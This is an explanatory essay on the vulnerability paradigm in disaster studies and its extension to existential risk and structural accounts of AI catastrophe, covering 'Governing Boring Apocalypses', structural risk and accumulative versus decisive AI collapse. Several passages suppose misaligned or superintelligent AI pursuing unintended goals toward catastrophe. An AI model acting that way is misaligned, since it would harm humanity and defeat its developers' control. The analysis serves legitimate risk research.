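# The vulnerability paradigm in disaster studies and structural accounts of AI catastrophe

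## What does it mean to say that vulnerability causes disasters?

The vulnerability paradigm is a school of thought in disaster studies, the branch of social science that deals with events such as floods, famines and earthquakes. Its proponents explain disasters mainly by the way societies leave some people easy to harm, and they treat the natural event as a trigger. The idea took shape in the 1970s. In 2018 Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas applied it to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Structural accounts of AI risk similarly trace catastrophe to institutions and incentives. Other accounts emphasize misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Judging these comparisons requires knowing what the original theory claims, and disaster researchers have given more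 than one version of it.

A hazard is an event, process or agent that can do harm, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability covers the features of people, groups or societies that make them more likely to be harmed by a hazard and less able to recover. Exposure is the contact between a hazard and what it can harm, as when a family lives on a flood plain.

### The "dominant view" and its critics

In the decades after the Second World War, most Western researchers saw a disaster as the collision of an extreme physical event with a population. They also explained what made a place dangerous by its physical features, such as a steep hillside, a flat coastline or a nearby fault. The geographer Hewitt (1983) called this the "dominant view" in *Interpretations of Calamity*, where he collected essays by its critics. Malm (2023) labels it geophysicalism in *The dialectics of disaster*, a history and critique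 of the field.

Hewitt objected to the dominant view's account of normality as much as to its account of causation. On that view, a disaster interrupts ordinary life, and recovery means returning to it. *At Risk* (Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues 2003; first published in 1994), still the fullest statement of the alternative, adopts Hewitt's image of an "archipelago" to which researchers had banished disasters, cut off from the rest of social life. It also adopts his claim that everyday material conditions "prefigure" the losses. Michael Watts's chapter in the 1983 volume offers evidence from a drought in northern Nigeria. As Malm summarises it, rich households withstood the drought because they owned large herds and other assets, while poorer ones were ruined. Both groups experienced the same drought, so it cannot explain the difference between them. Watts considered the drought "a catalyst"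 at most.

The best-known early argument that vulnerability causes disasters is *Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters*, which Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner published in *Nature* in 1976. Disasters seemed to be growing more frequent and more deadly. They reasoned that if neither geology nor climate had changed much in recent years, the probability of extreme events had stayed constant, so growing vulnerability must explain the rise. They traced that growth to poverty, because a minority controlled the resources and the real standard of living of many others was falling.

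This argument works by elimination, so it is only sound if it rules out the other explanations. Better reporting would also raise the count of disasters, as would population growth, because more people on the same coast means more exposure even if no individual has become easier to harm. The argument also assumes a stable climate, and that premise has held up least well.

Some geographers had meanwhile explained disasters partly by human choice, arguing that people have limited knowledge and limited powers of reasoning ("bounded rationality"), misread nature, and so keep rebuilding on the ruins. Wisner and colleagues respond with the example of a hillside slum. If rents and land ownership make an unstable slope the closest place to work where a casual labourer can live, people will settle there almost regardless of landslides, even if nobody misjudges the danger.

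### What the multiplication sign claims

Wisner and colleagues define vulnerability as the characteristics of a person or group, and of their situation, that influence their "capacity to anticipate, cope with, resist and recover from" a natural hazard. The definition extends over time, because people who cannot rebuild their livelihood after one flood are worse off when the next one comes. They apply the term only to people, and describe buildings as unsafe and slopes as hazardous. Vulnerability is closely associated with poverty but is not the same thing. They criticize earlier writers for stopping at "poverty" or "crowded conditions" without explaining how such a widespread condition leads to loss in a particular mudslide.

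Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues, in *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, an excerpt from the same book, compress the relation into what they call a pseudo-equation:

R = H × V

Here R is the risk of disaster, H the hazard and V vulnerability. Because H and V are multiplied, the risk is zero if either one is zero. A cyclone over an empty ocean is not a disaster, and in theory neither is a cyclone that hits people who are not vulnerable to it. *Remaking the world in our own image* (Bankoff, 2018) gives the 1994 formula with a plus sign. That would be a different theory, because in a sum a hazard produces risk even when vulnerability is zero.

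Beyond this the sign claims very little. The formula comes without units for H or V, so nobody can compute R from it, and it gives no ground for ranking the two factors: halve either one and the product halves. What it does support is a statement about differences. If two groups meet the same hazard, H cancels out,

R₁ / R₂ = V₁ / V₂

and whatever separates their losses must lie in vulnerability. Watts's drought has this form. So has the argument of 1976, with two dates in place of two groups. Had vulnerability stayed fixed while the hazards varied, the same arithmetic would have credited everything to nature.

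Wisner and colleagues describe two contrasting disasters. In 1976 an earthquake in Guatemala killed slum dwellers and poor Mayan villagers at the highest rates, while the middle class had better-built houses on safer sites. One journalist called it a "class-quake". In 1986 a cloud of carbon dioxide rose from Lake Nyos in Cameroon, spread through the surrounding villages and killed 1,700 people in their sleep, rich and poor alike. Social position explains a good deal about who died in Guatemala but nothing about who died at Lake Nyos. The villagers there were still vulnerable in the sense that none of them had any protection, but the remedy acted on the hazard, using pipes to vent the gas from the lake safely.

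The formula has no separate term for exposure. V includes it, because the accompanying text counts the vulnerable people present where and when the hazard strikes. PreventionWeb, the United Nations' information site on disaster risk, now separates the two and gives risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, because people can live within reach of a hazard without being susceptible to it. The separation helps with measurement, but it can hide the fact that exposure is often itself a result of vulnerability. Faas points out in *Disaster vulnerability in anthropological perspective* that people live in dangerous places because they cannot afford safer ones. An executive in Topanga Canyon, near Los Angeles, and a squatter above Rio de Janeiro may both face landslides, but the executive chose the slope for the view and probably has insurance.

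### From root causes to unsafe conditions

The formula does not explain where V comes from. Wisner and colleagues offer the pressure and release model to trace its origins. They compare a disaster to a nutcracker, with the hazard pressing from one side and a chain of social causes from the other. An investigator can start from the damage and work back along the chain.

Unsafe conditions, such as flimsy houses on steep ground, dangerous livelihoods or a poor food supply, are closest to the event. Dynamic pressures lie behind them and are the more recent processes that turn general arrangements into local danger. Wisner and colleagues discuss seven of them: population change, urbanisation, war, global economic pressures (foreign debt above all), the degradation of natural resources, global environmental change and adverse agrarian trends. The root causes are furthest back and consist of the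 ideologies and the political and economic systems that determine who has power and resources. "Release", the practical half of the model, means lowering risk by lowering vulnerability. Wisner and colleagues think this requires work on the whole chain, since new unsafe conditions will otherwise replace the old. The model has spread into public health. *(Re-) conceptualising vulnerability as a part of risk in global health emergency* adapts it to health emergencies and adds exposure explicitly, on the ground that the original left its place unclear.

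The causal chain behind the 1985 Mexico City earthquake disaster is unusually long. In 1521, after defeating the Aztecs, the Spanish sited the future city on the bed of a lake they had drained. Wisner and colleagues count that decision as a root cause because it shaped vulnerability for centuries. The dynamic pressures include the city's modern growth and the inflation of the years before 1985, which the first edition of the book identifies as a contributor to the disaster. These pressures crowded people into buildings on soft, wet clay, which was the unsafe condition. The hazard was an earthquake on 19 September 1985 off the Pacific coast, more than 300 kilometres away. The clay amplified the shaking, buildings on the old lake bed collapsed and thousands of people died, while districts on firmer ground suffered relatively little damage.

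The example is also hard to fit into the model. The clay made the shaking worse, so a seismologist would count it as part of the hazard, but it is a social fact that a large city stands on it. The lake bed therefore belongs to both the hazard and the vulnerability sides of the nutcracker, and there is no obvious way to divide the deaths between them. Root causes are also easy to name in hindsight. Many cities stand on bad ground for old reasons, and the model has no rule for when to stop tracing causes back, or for deciding which of several distant causes made the difference.

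At the household level, the book adds the access model, which tracks what people can draw on before and after a hazard strikes: income, land and tools, but also information, legal rights and social networks. The model explains why large numbers of working-class residents refused to move to the outskirts after the 1985 earthquake. Wisner and colleagues explain that a home near the centre was itself a resource, since fares from the edge of the city would have taken up much of a small budget. Faas describes something similar around Tungurahua, an Ecuadorian volcano that erupted in 1999 and again in 2006. The state and a relief organisation built large resettlements on urban plots, with no farmland and no other work available. A planner who looked only at exposure would have counted the move as a success, but many of the resettled farmers went on working their fields below the volcano, at the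 risk of eviction from the new houses.

### What the loss figures can show

Cases like these cannot show how general the pattern is. The broadest figures in Wisner and colleagues come from the International Red Cross, which sorted 2,557 disasters triggered by natural events between 1991 and 2000 according to the Human Development Index, a national score combining income, health and education.

| Human development | Deaths per disaster | Loss per disaster (US$ millions) |
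|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,052 | 79 |
| Medium | 145 | 209 |
| High | 23 | 636 |

On average, a disaster killed about 46 times as many people in a country with a low score as in one with a high score. Half of the disasters happened in the middle group, but two-thirds of the deaths were in the low group and only 2 per cent were in the high group. The United Nations Development Programme later tested more than 200 possible indicators against the record for 1980 to 1999 and again found that the index was the best predictor of deaths.

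These results help answer an objection to the book from Phil O'Keefe, who co-wrote the 1976 paper, and Neil Middleton. They said the book's reasoning was circular because it used poverty both to explain vulnerability and to prove it. Wisner and colleagues replied that they were describing an actual vicious circle, in which each disaster leaves its victims weaker before the next, rather than a tautology. The reply is sound as long as researchers measure vulnerability by something other than the damage it is supposed to explain. The development index meets this condition because it doesn't include disaster losses.

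The comparison does not isolate vulnerability, though, because countries also differ in the hazards they face and in how many people live within reach of them. Droughts and famines made up 87 per cent of recorded deaths from natural hazards in the twentieth century, so a group of drought-prone countries will look worse for that reason as well. Causation may also run in the other direction, since repeated disasters hold back development. By contrast, financial losses per event were eight times as high in the rich countries, presumably because they had more to lose.

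The death counts are unreliable. Even in the United States, which keeps good records, the toll of the 1994 Northridge earthquake is given as 33, 57 or more than 150, depending on which deaths are attributed to the earthquake. Official databases leave out whole famines, including the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1961, which may have killed 30 million people. Such errors probably don't add up to a factor of 46. But we can't tell from these figures how much of that factor is due to vulnerability and how much to exposure or a different mix of hazards. That would require death rates among people in the path of events of similar strength.

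The comparison over time is even harder. Wisner and colleagues observe that great disasters became more common between 1950 and 1999. They concede that better reporting explains some of the rise, but they think it does not explain all of it. Here too they assume that the number of hazard events had not increased.

### How strong is the claim?

Supporters of the paradigm differ in how strongly they state it. *Disaster vulnerability by demographics?* calls vulnerabilities "the fundamental cause of disasters rather than natural hazards". Oliver-Smith, Alcántara-Ayala and colleagues come close to this in their 2016 research guide, *Forensic Investigations of Disasters*, when they write that social priorities and decisions "dominantly" condition the risk. In their formal wording, Wisner and colleagues ask more modestly that the social production of vulnerability receive "at least the same degree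 of importance" as natural hazards, although elsewhere their book gives natural events only "secondary consideration". The 1976 paper, in a passage reprinted by the Hong Kong outlet CUP, insisted on recognising both the physical event and the vulnerable population.

The modest version is a claim about where researchers should look, and the evidence supports it. A crude index of development predicts deaths well enough that a study of disasters that leaves out society is missing something large. The strong version is harder to assess, because hazard and vulnerability multiply, so neither is the bigger cause in general. The claim is true or false only for a specific comparison. It looks right for a comparison between classes in Guatemala City but wrong for one between the villagers at Lake Nyos. Wisner and colleagues themselves write that the relative contribution of nature and society varies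 from disaster to disaster.

Malm raises a deeper objection to the pressure and release model, which puts society on one side and nature on the other. That division works only if hazards are chance events with a fixed probability, and climate change undermines it because people are now making storms, droughts and heatwaves worse. *At Risk* at one point lists global warming among the dynamic pressures, alongside factors such as debt. Malm objects that it belongs on the hazard side because it drives hazards.

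Malm's example is Khuzestan, an Iranian oil province that has suffered extreme heat, drought and dust storms. The National Iranian Oil Company ranks sixth among the companies whose products have added most to atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1880. While searching for more oil, it also drained a large wetland that used to hold back the dust. The same industry thus worsened the hazard and removed the protection against it. Malm thinks vulnerability still matters, and expects the poor to suffer first and worst for as long as warming can still be slowed. Some earlier work in the field held that societies cannot prevent most hazards and can only soften their effects. But people can stop producing a hazard that they create, so saying that society caused a disaster no longer means the same as saying that vulnerability caused it.

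Another objection is that the concept of vulnerability stigmatises the places it describes. Bankoff places it in a Western tradition that has cast much of the world as disease-ridden, poor and prone to disaster, and therefore in need of outside expertise. Everyone is vulnerable to something, but in practice researchers apply the word to people in poorer countries. Wisner and colleagues accept Bankoff's account as accurate but consider it of little use for preventing disasters. That is a weak reply, since a useful concept can still stigmatise people.

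Vulnerability theorists have a better reply to Bankoff in their own material. Their theory is about people and their situations, and they find vulnerability inside rich countries too. Near Los Angeles, for example, young immigrant mothers live beside a harbour exposed to explosions and toxic plumes, two miles from mansions above the Pacific. Malm notes that 11 of the 13 people who died when storm Ida flooded New York in 2021 lived in basement apartments. Bankoff's warning applies more strongly to national rankings, including the development index, which turn a fact about groups into a label for a country. Bankoff doesn't want to drop the subject of vulnerability, either. The same article is at least as critical of "resilience", the term that replaced vulnerability in official use after the Cold War, because it shifts responsibility from social structures to the people at risk.

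Despite the paradigm's influence, Oliver-Smith and colleagues found in 2016 that research still concentrated on physical hazards and the immediate causes of loss. The reasons are partly political. Attributing a disaster to an earthquake blames nobody, whereas an inquiry into vulnerability tends to trace the losses to somebody's decision. The measures Wisner and colleagues have in mind, such as land reform or the enforcement of building codes, also take something away from people with power. Physical science has larger budgets, and firms sell engineering solutions. Wind and ground motion are also easier to study because instruments can record them directly, while vulnerability can be fully observed only after the damage is done. None of this makes hazard research mistaken, and one reviewer of *At Risk* worried that the book's attention to root causes would distract from less ambitious state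 measures that save lives.

The book also identifies limits to its approach. It leaves aside mass extinctions, such as the one that ended the dinosaurs, as beyond the scale of human systems. It discusses the Black Death and the influenza of 1918–1919 only in passing, partly as limiting cases, because social group apparently had little effect on who died. It omits nuclear war because humans cause it directly, and it omits Chernobyl and other technological failures for a related reason. The book aimed to show that people contribute to disasters usually blamed on nature, and the human role in technological failures was already widely accepted.

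## How did "Governing Boring Apocalypses" apply the idea to human extinction?

Research on existential risk deals mainly with the subjects that *At Risk* leaves out. Much of it starts from the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term. In *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), he sorted risks into a grid of six boxes by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person would be affected). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013), he offered a finer grid, in which an existential risk is "crushing" in severity and affects all future generations.

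Bostrom also sorted the outcomes into four types, which Sundaram and Mani (2025) recount in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster office and the International Science Council. A "bang" is a sudden extinction. In a "crunch", people survive but can never develop further. A "shriek" is an advanced future that realises only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually loses what people now value.

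Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, mostly accept this account of outcomes but object to the narrow range of causes that researchers had considered. Most had looked for single events that could kill everyone directly and fairly soon, such as an asteroid impact, a nuclear war or the arrival of misaligned AI. Liu and colleagues think humanity could reach the same end more slowly, through interacting processes that would each look too minor to study as an existential risk. These are the "boring apocalypses" of the title.

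The criticism applies better to the field than to Bostrom. His category of "whimpers" covers gradual catastrophes by definition, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that he drew the grid only to separate existential risks from lesser misfortunes. They also credit earlier work on AI arms races and on disasters that compound each other.

"Governing Boring Apocalypses" mainly warns that if experts offer governments a simple technical remedy, such as faster vaccine production or subsidies for AI safety research, politicians may adopt it and avoid harder reforms. The resulting safety would be "symbolic". For example, humanity might prevent a nuclear war but succumb to social strife or ecosystem collapse a few decades later.

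### Three factors and a trigger

To widen the search, Liu and colleagues borrow a formula from disaster studies:

Existential Risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure

"Governing Boring Apocalypses" defines a hazard as the external source of peril, and vulnerabilities as weaknesses within human social, political, economic or legal systems that make humanity more likely to succumb. Put briefly, the hazard is the cause of humanity's death and the vulnerability is the manner of it. The paper calls exposure the "reaction surface" between the two.

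The word "existential" can then attach to any of the three factors:

Existential Risk = Existential Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure

Existential Risk = Hazard × Existential Vulnerability × Exposure

Existential Risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Existential Exposure

The first version describes the cases the field already studied. In the other two, the hazard is ordinary, and the danger comes from the condition of society or from how society is exposed to it.

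In a note, the authors warn that the formula is not a valid equation and only expresses how the variables are related. They do not say exactly what makes one factor existential. The simplest reading is a threshold. If T is the level of harm from which humanity cannot recover, an outcome is existential when

H × V × E ≥ T

An existential hazard is so large that the product H × V × E passes T at any realistic level of vulnerability and exposure. For an ordinary hazard, the product passes T only if V × E is at least T / H, so a smaller hazard requires a greater combination of vulnerability and exposure.

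Liu and colleagues keep the hazard in every version because even a very fragile system needs a trigger, but the trigger can be insignificant or consist of many small events that nobody notices. They take this idea from historians of collapse. Jared Diamond described the fall of civilisations as a long process with many interacting causes, while Niall Ferguson compared civilisations to a sandcastle that stands until one more grain brings it down. The two accounts are compatible if weaknesses build up slowly and the failure comes fast. Past collapses were regional, but formerly separate civilisations have now merged into one system.

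This comes close to the strong version of the vulnerability paradigm. Small shocks happen all the time, so if one of them could be enough to cause a catastrophe, the hazard explains almost nothing about why the catastrophe occurred. The historical evidence does not extend to extinction, however, because past collapses left survivors. Liu and colleagues suggest that a collapse today might lead to an existential outcome or even amount to one, but they do not trace the steps from a failed civilisation to extinction or permanent ruin.

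### Sorting weaknesses by fault

Most of the paper is a taxonomy. Liu and colleagues, writing from the perspective of law and policy, sort vulnerabilities by how far human conduct is responsible for them. Three of their four categories match legal ideas: omission (failing to act), negligence (acting without proper care to prevent foreseeable harm), and intention (acting to bring about a result). A parallel list covers exposure, with "indirect" and "direct" in place of "passive" and "active".

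| Category | Legal idea (for vulnerability) | Example of vulnerability | Example of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological | None | The human body needs a nearly constant supply of food, water and air | Earth lies within reach of asteroids |
| Passive / indirect | Omission | Nobody has deployed a defence against asteroids | Unsustainable fishing and hunting |
| Active / direct | Negligence | Centralised, uniform power grids that a solar flare could disable | Radio messages to possible alien civilisations |
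| Intentional | Intention | Nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false | Nuclear and biological weapons kept for deterrence |

"Governing Boring Apocalypses" divides both passive and active vulnerabilities into built, institutional and cultural ones. Built vulnerabilities include the lack of a warning system for supervolcanoes and a security flaw in computer chips used worldwide. Institutional vulnerabilities come from the top down, as when governments fail to coordinate on a known danger such as climate change. Cultural ones come from the bottom up and include greeting customs that spread disease and the habit of ridiculing talk of extinction.

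"Governing Boring Apocalypses" needs a category for intention because better engineering alone cannot remove a danger that a government maintains on purpose. In the nuclear example, a state that plans to launch on warning accepts a higher chance of accidental war to make its threat credible. The paper quotes the economist Kenneth Boulding, who argued that weapons with no chance of going off would deter nobody.

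The legal categories help to identify where regulation could work. For example, legislation can require a more varied power grid but cannot remove the human need for oxygen. The categories are less useful for setting priorities, because the lists range from the laws of physics to social norms that favour large families, with no estimate of how much each item adds to the risk. They also lack the causal chain of the pressure and release model. Calling a fragile grid negligent does not explain who built it that way or what they gained, although "Governing Boring Apocalypses" does note that competition and the pursuit of efficiency tend to reduce resilience.

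### Superintelligence as sufficient but unnecessary

AI is the paper's first extended example. In 2018 the debate over catastrophic AI centred on superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans, and on whether its goals would match human interests. Liu and colleagues agree that such a system could cause an existential catastrophe and that technical work on the problem is necessary. But they deny that catastrophe requires superintelligence, and say that human-level intelligence already seems enough to pose a range of existential risks.

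The main example in "Governing Boring Apocalypses" is surveillance using narrow AI, which performs specific tasks. Automated hacking, data analysis and drones might help governments catch someone engineering a pandemic. A totalitarian regime could use the same tools to find and repress its opponents. The tools could also reveal nuclear forces that a state had believed were hidden. Nuclear deterrence depends partly on each side's confidence that its forces would survive a first strike, so better detection could weaken deterrence even if the AI worked as intended.

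A second, more diffuse group of effects includes unemployment, automated cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda. These would not cause extinction directly, but Liu and colleagues fear that they could make the public anxious and distrustful, provoke hasty regulation and damage international cooperation. Governments would then be less able to deal with AI, climate change or synthetic biology.

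These examples show that AI can affect more than one factor in the formula. Improved detection makes nuclear forces more vulnerable, while the loss of cooperation weakens the response to every hazard. "Governing Boring Apocalypses" does not estimate how likely any of the sequences is, or how often one would end in an existential outcome rather than a lesser disaster. The examples show that a list of hazards is incomplete if superintelligence is its only entry under "AI", which is a weaker conclusion than the paper's suggestion that boring apocalypses may prove the more serious problem.

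### Where the scheme strains

Liu and colleagues concede that some hazards are so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter. They mention a physics experiment that makes this region of space uninhabitable, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living. Vulnerability is still technically present in these cases, and Liu and colleagues list our dependence on the existing laws of physics as an ontological vulnerability. But everyone shares it and nobody can reduce it, so the only useful measures act on the hazard, as they did at Lake Nyos.

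AI is harder to classify. The paper defines a hazard as external, yet people build AI within the society it endangers. The tables list "misaligned, 'apocalyptic' AI" as an intended vulnerability and AI in general as an indirect exposure, while elsewhere the paper describes AI as a technology that poses existential hazards. "Intended" is an especially odd label for misaligned AI, since its developers did not choose its goals. By the paper's own legal analogy, careless development would be negligence. The paper also calls the physics experiment a hazard in one passage and an exposure in another, explaining in a note that somebody decides to run it.

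The inconsistency arises because AI is a hazard when an analyst looks at the destructive process but seems to belong with the social conditions when the analyst looks at the decision to build it. The lake bed under Mexico City raised the same difficulty. Multiplication requires separate factors, so an analyst who enters AI under all three headings risks counting one danger several times.

The two accounts also differ in what they call vulnerable. Wisner and colleagues compare groups of people within a society, whereas Liu and colleagues describe institutions, power grids and the whole species as vulnerable. The older argument could be tested by comparing how different groups fared in the same hazard, but humanity as a whole can't be compared with another human species that met the same hazard and survived.

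Applying the idea to extinction also changes its politics. Liu and colleagues illustrate intentional exposure with New Orleans, which the US government spent billions rebuilding after Hurricane Katrina although the city remained unsafe. They conclude that "we" sometimes choose exposure over safety for reasons of culture, history, identity or economy. That description does not fit the slum dwellers in *At Risk*, who had little choice. The 2018 paper briefly mentions global inequality as a possible driver of exposure. Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, but a sequence of failures leading to it could still begin among the people with the least protection.

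*Governing Boring Apocalypses* mainly borrows disaster research's vocabulary and its general claim that a hazard is only part of a risk. It leaves out the field's detailed explanation of how societies make particular groups vulnerable. For its risk formula, the paper cites *At Risk* and a chapter by Ronald Perry on the definition of disaster, and it describes this way of breaking down risk as common in the field. It does not cite Hewitt. It relies on historians for its account of collapse and on the sociologist Charles Perrow for technological failure. The paper also has an institutional link to disaster studies, since the University of Copenhagen lists it under its Copenhagen Center for Disaster Research.

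In another note, Liu and colleagues distinguished their scheme from one that Shahar Avin and colleagues published the same year. Avin's group asked which critical system a threat would damage, how the harm would spread worldwide and why people would fail to prevent it. Sundaram and Mani explain that in the group's asteroid example, nobody can stop the impact, dust spreads around the globe, and food production fails for lack of sunlight. Liu and colleagues left a comparison of the two schemes to others.

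"Governing Boring Apocalypses" acknowledges several limits to its approach. Attempts to reduce a vulnerability may create new dangers, as medical treatment sometimes does. Working through law and policy brings in the known flaws of institutions, and the added complexity makes it harder to design a response. Whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks is, in the paper's words, "open for discussion".

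### Reception among researchers on existential risk

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, made the most forceful later case against what they call hazard-centrism. They argue that researchers who look for one event capable of killing everyone end up favouring the most speculative dangers. They think it is better to ask how much a process adds to the overall likelihood of extinction, given the state of the world. They also suggest that exposure gets so little attention because scholars who assume a technology is inevitable see little point in asking how humanity might avoid contact with it.

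Cremer and Kemp counted 24 citations of the 2018 paper in May 2021, against 1,046 for Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers combined. They call the comparison imperfect, and the main reason is that Bostrom's papers are older. Measured in citations per paper per year, the ratio falls from more than forty to one to roughly five to one. They add that alternative frameworks had found little application, kept Bostrom's definition of existential risk and ignored response risk, the harm that comes from trying to reduce a danger. The last criticism is too harsh on Liu and colleagues, who warn about such harm, although their formula has no term for it.

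*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) cites "Governing Boring Apocalypses", and when SJ Beard and Tom Hobson reprinted the paper in a 2024 anthology, the introductory note called its approach "now widely adopted". Sundaram and Mani call the framing influential, though their review leaves exposure out of the formula. Their best example is a 2021 study by Mani and others, which identified "pinch points" where shipping lanes, submarine cables and other critical systems cluster near volcanoes, so that a moderate eruption could do worldwide damage. The arrangement of society makes an ordinary hazard worse in this case, but the example depends heavily on location, which is the exposure factor their formula omits.

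Much of this recognition comes from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, where Kemp, Sundaram, Mani, Beard and Hobson have all worked. Liu, Lauta and Maas presented their paper at one of its conferences in 2016. The praise shows that the idea took hold at the Centre, but it is weaker evidence of the idea's reach elsewhere.

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues 2025), written mostly by researchers from the same centre, is the most substantial revision of the approach. It credits the 2018 paper, among others, with showing the importance of vulnerability, but drops the requirement that a hazard be external. Climate change, nuclear weapons and advanced AI are instead treated as hazards that arise within the global system, which removes the main confusion over AI. The paper also folds exposure into vulnerability, because the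 two are hard to separate in a global disaster. Air travel, for example, is both a weakness of the system and the means by which a local outbreak reaches everyone.

Arnscheidt and colleagues add a process that the 2018 paper only sketched. They call it amplification, meaning the growth of a shock, and a society's vulnerability determines how far that growth can go. They borrow a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if they fall, they all fall at once. Trade and transport networks similarly absorb small shocks and spread large ones. In 2021, a single ship blocking the Suez Canal cost billions of dollars in lost trade. They think AI's destabilising effects could be amplified into a catastrophe before any system reaches general intelligence, and cite Atoosa Kasirzadeh's work on these effects, among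 other sources. They avoid the term "existential risk" and take the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough benchmark, so their argument supports the 2018 paper more directly on global catastrophe than on extinction.

Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) also analyse existential risk through hazard, exposure and vulnerability in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing for the UN disaster office and the International Science Council. But they take these terms from the UN's own glossary, so the similar vocabulary need not be a sign of influence. They even begin with hazards, partly to connect with existing research on existential risk. They surveyed experts about a UN catalogue of 302 hazards, and ten emerged as the most likely to escalate into a global catastrophe. AI was not in the catalogue, but respondents named it as a gap. The briefing treats AI as a process that can magnify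 hazards, exposures and vulnerabilities, and as an existential risk in its own right.

Even sympathetic readers have complained that "Governing Boring Apocalypses" opens the discussion without working out what humanity's vulnerabilities and exposures are. Liu and colleagues describe their work as "early tentative steps". The volcano study went further for one hazard by identifying specific regions where critical systems are at risk, but the 2018 paper has no equivalent for AI.

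## Which accounts of AI catastrophe place the cause in social structure?

The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the term "structural risk" to the discussion of AI in a short article, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the year after "Governing Boring Apocalypses" appeared. Analysts at the time sorted the dangers of AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which somebody uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories tend to cover only the last step in a chain of causes, either the system that failed or the person who misused it. The usual remedies, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits, then address only that step.

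Their first illustration is the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways contributed to its outbreak because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still dispute how much this mattered. If the interpretation is right, the railways did harm even though they ran as designed and nobody misused them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider how AI and its social setting affect each other. AI may change the situation in which people make decisions. If it strengthens attack more than defence in computer networks, for instance, even a state that only wants to protect itself has more reason to break into its rivals' systems first. Existing institutions and incentives also shape how people build and use AI. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators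 later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify a structural cause by imagining one person or organisation behaving differently. If the risk stays about the same, the cause lies in the situation. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving. The Uber case meets the test only loosely. That crash would probably not have happened if the engineers had left the brake on, but other teams would still have been under pressure to make similar trade-offs. The test therefore suits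 the frequency of crashes better than any single one. It applies in the same way to the hillside slum in *At Risk*, where moving one family protects that family, but another labourer who has to live near work will take the plot.

The two ideas of structure still differ. *At Risk* uses social structure mainly to explain why some people suffer more than others when a hazard strikes, while in the Uber case it explains why engineers made a hazard worse. A structural account of AI can therefore be entirely about hazards, without any claim about who is vulnerable to them.

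### Is there such a thing as a structural risk?

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risks into structural causes, AI system causes and feedback loops. The first two correspond to the two directions of influence between social structure and AI. In feedback loops, each side worsens the other. For example, companies that fear falling behind may cut corners on safety, while states that fear their rivals put more money into AI, which speeds up the companies' race. Kilian admits that sorting risks this way is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", and he thinks most AI risks have structural underpinnings.

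If nearly every risk counts as structural, the label does not distinguish one risk from another. Some writers had already adopted structural risk as a third kind of risk. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), for instance, lists it beside accidents and misuse. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argue that structure is better understood as a perspective that anyone can take on any risk. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk from AI is structural, but one can still ask how far a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures. Clarke later became more doubtful, writing under the post that such categories mostly add "unnecessary/confusing abstraction", since harm often comes from a mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives.

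Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, classes the large majority of existential risk from AI as structural, "like climate change". Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but he expects many people to accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit. He objects to calling the result an accident, which makes it sound unforeseeable, or misuse, which suggests that someone intended harm.

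Rohin Shah replied in the comments that calling a catastrophe "structural" excuses people more than calling it an "accident" does. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas a problem "in the structure" seems to be no one's fault. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful.

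In disaster studies, looking for social causes usually makes it easier to hold someone responsible. With AI, the developers are easy to identify from the start, and explaining a catastrophe by social structure can draw attention away from them. Clarke and Whittlestone's account mostly avoids this problem because it requires comparing specific measures.

### Collapse by accumulation

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how social damage could lead to existential catastrophe. It contrasts this "accumulative" hypothesis with a "decisive" one, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that add up and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

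Kasirzadeh finds the decisive view stated most openly by the philosopher Toby Ord, who treats an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a series of events that are bad in sum. Ord may still allow for gradual causes, since he also calls the catastrophe "the point where we failed", and a society could approach such a point slowly. Kasirzadeh notes that he describes climate change as a gradual process, and her own scenario also has a decisive moment. The two hypotheses differ more clearly in what leads up to that moment. In the decisive hypothesis, a single AI system affects every part of society at once, whereas in hers, separate systems each disrupt some part of society and the disruptions combine.

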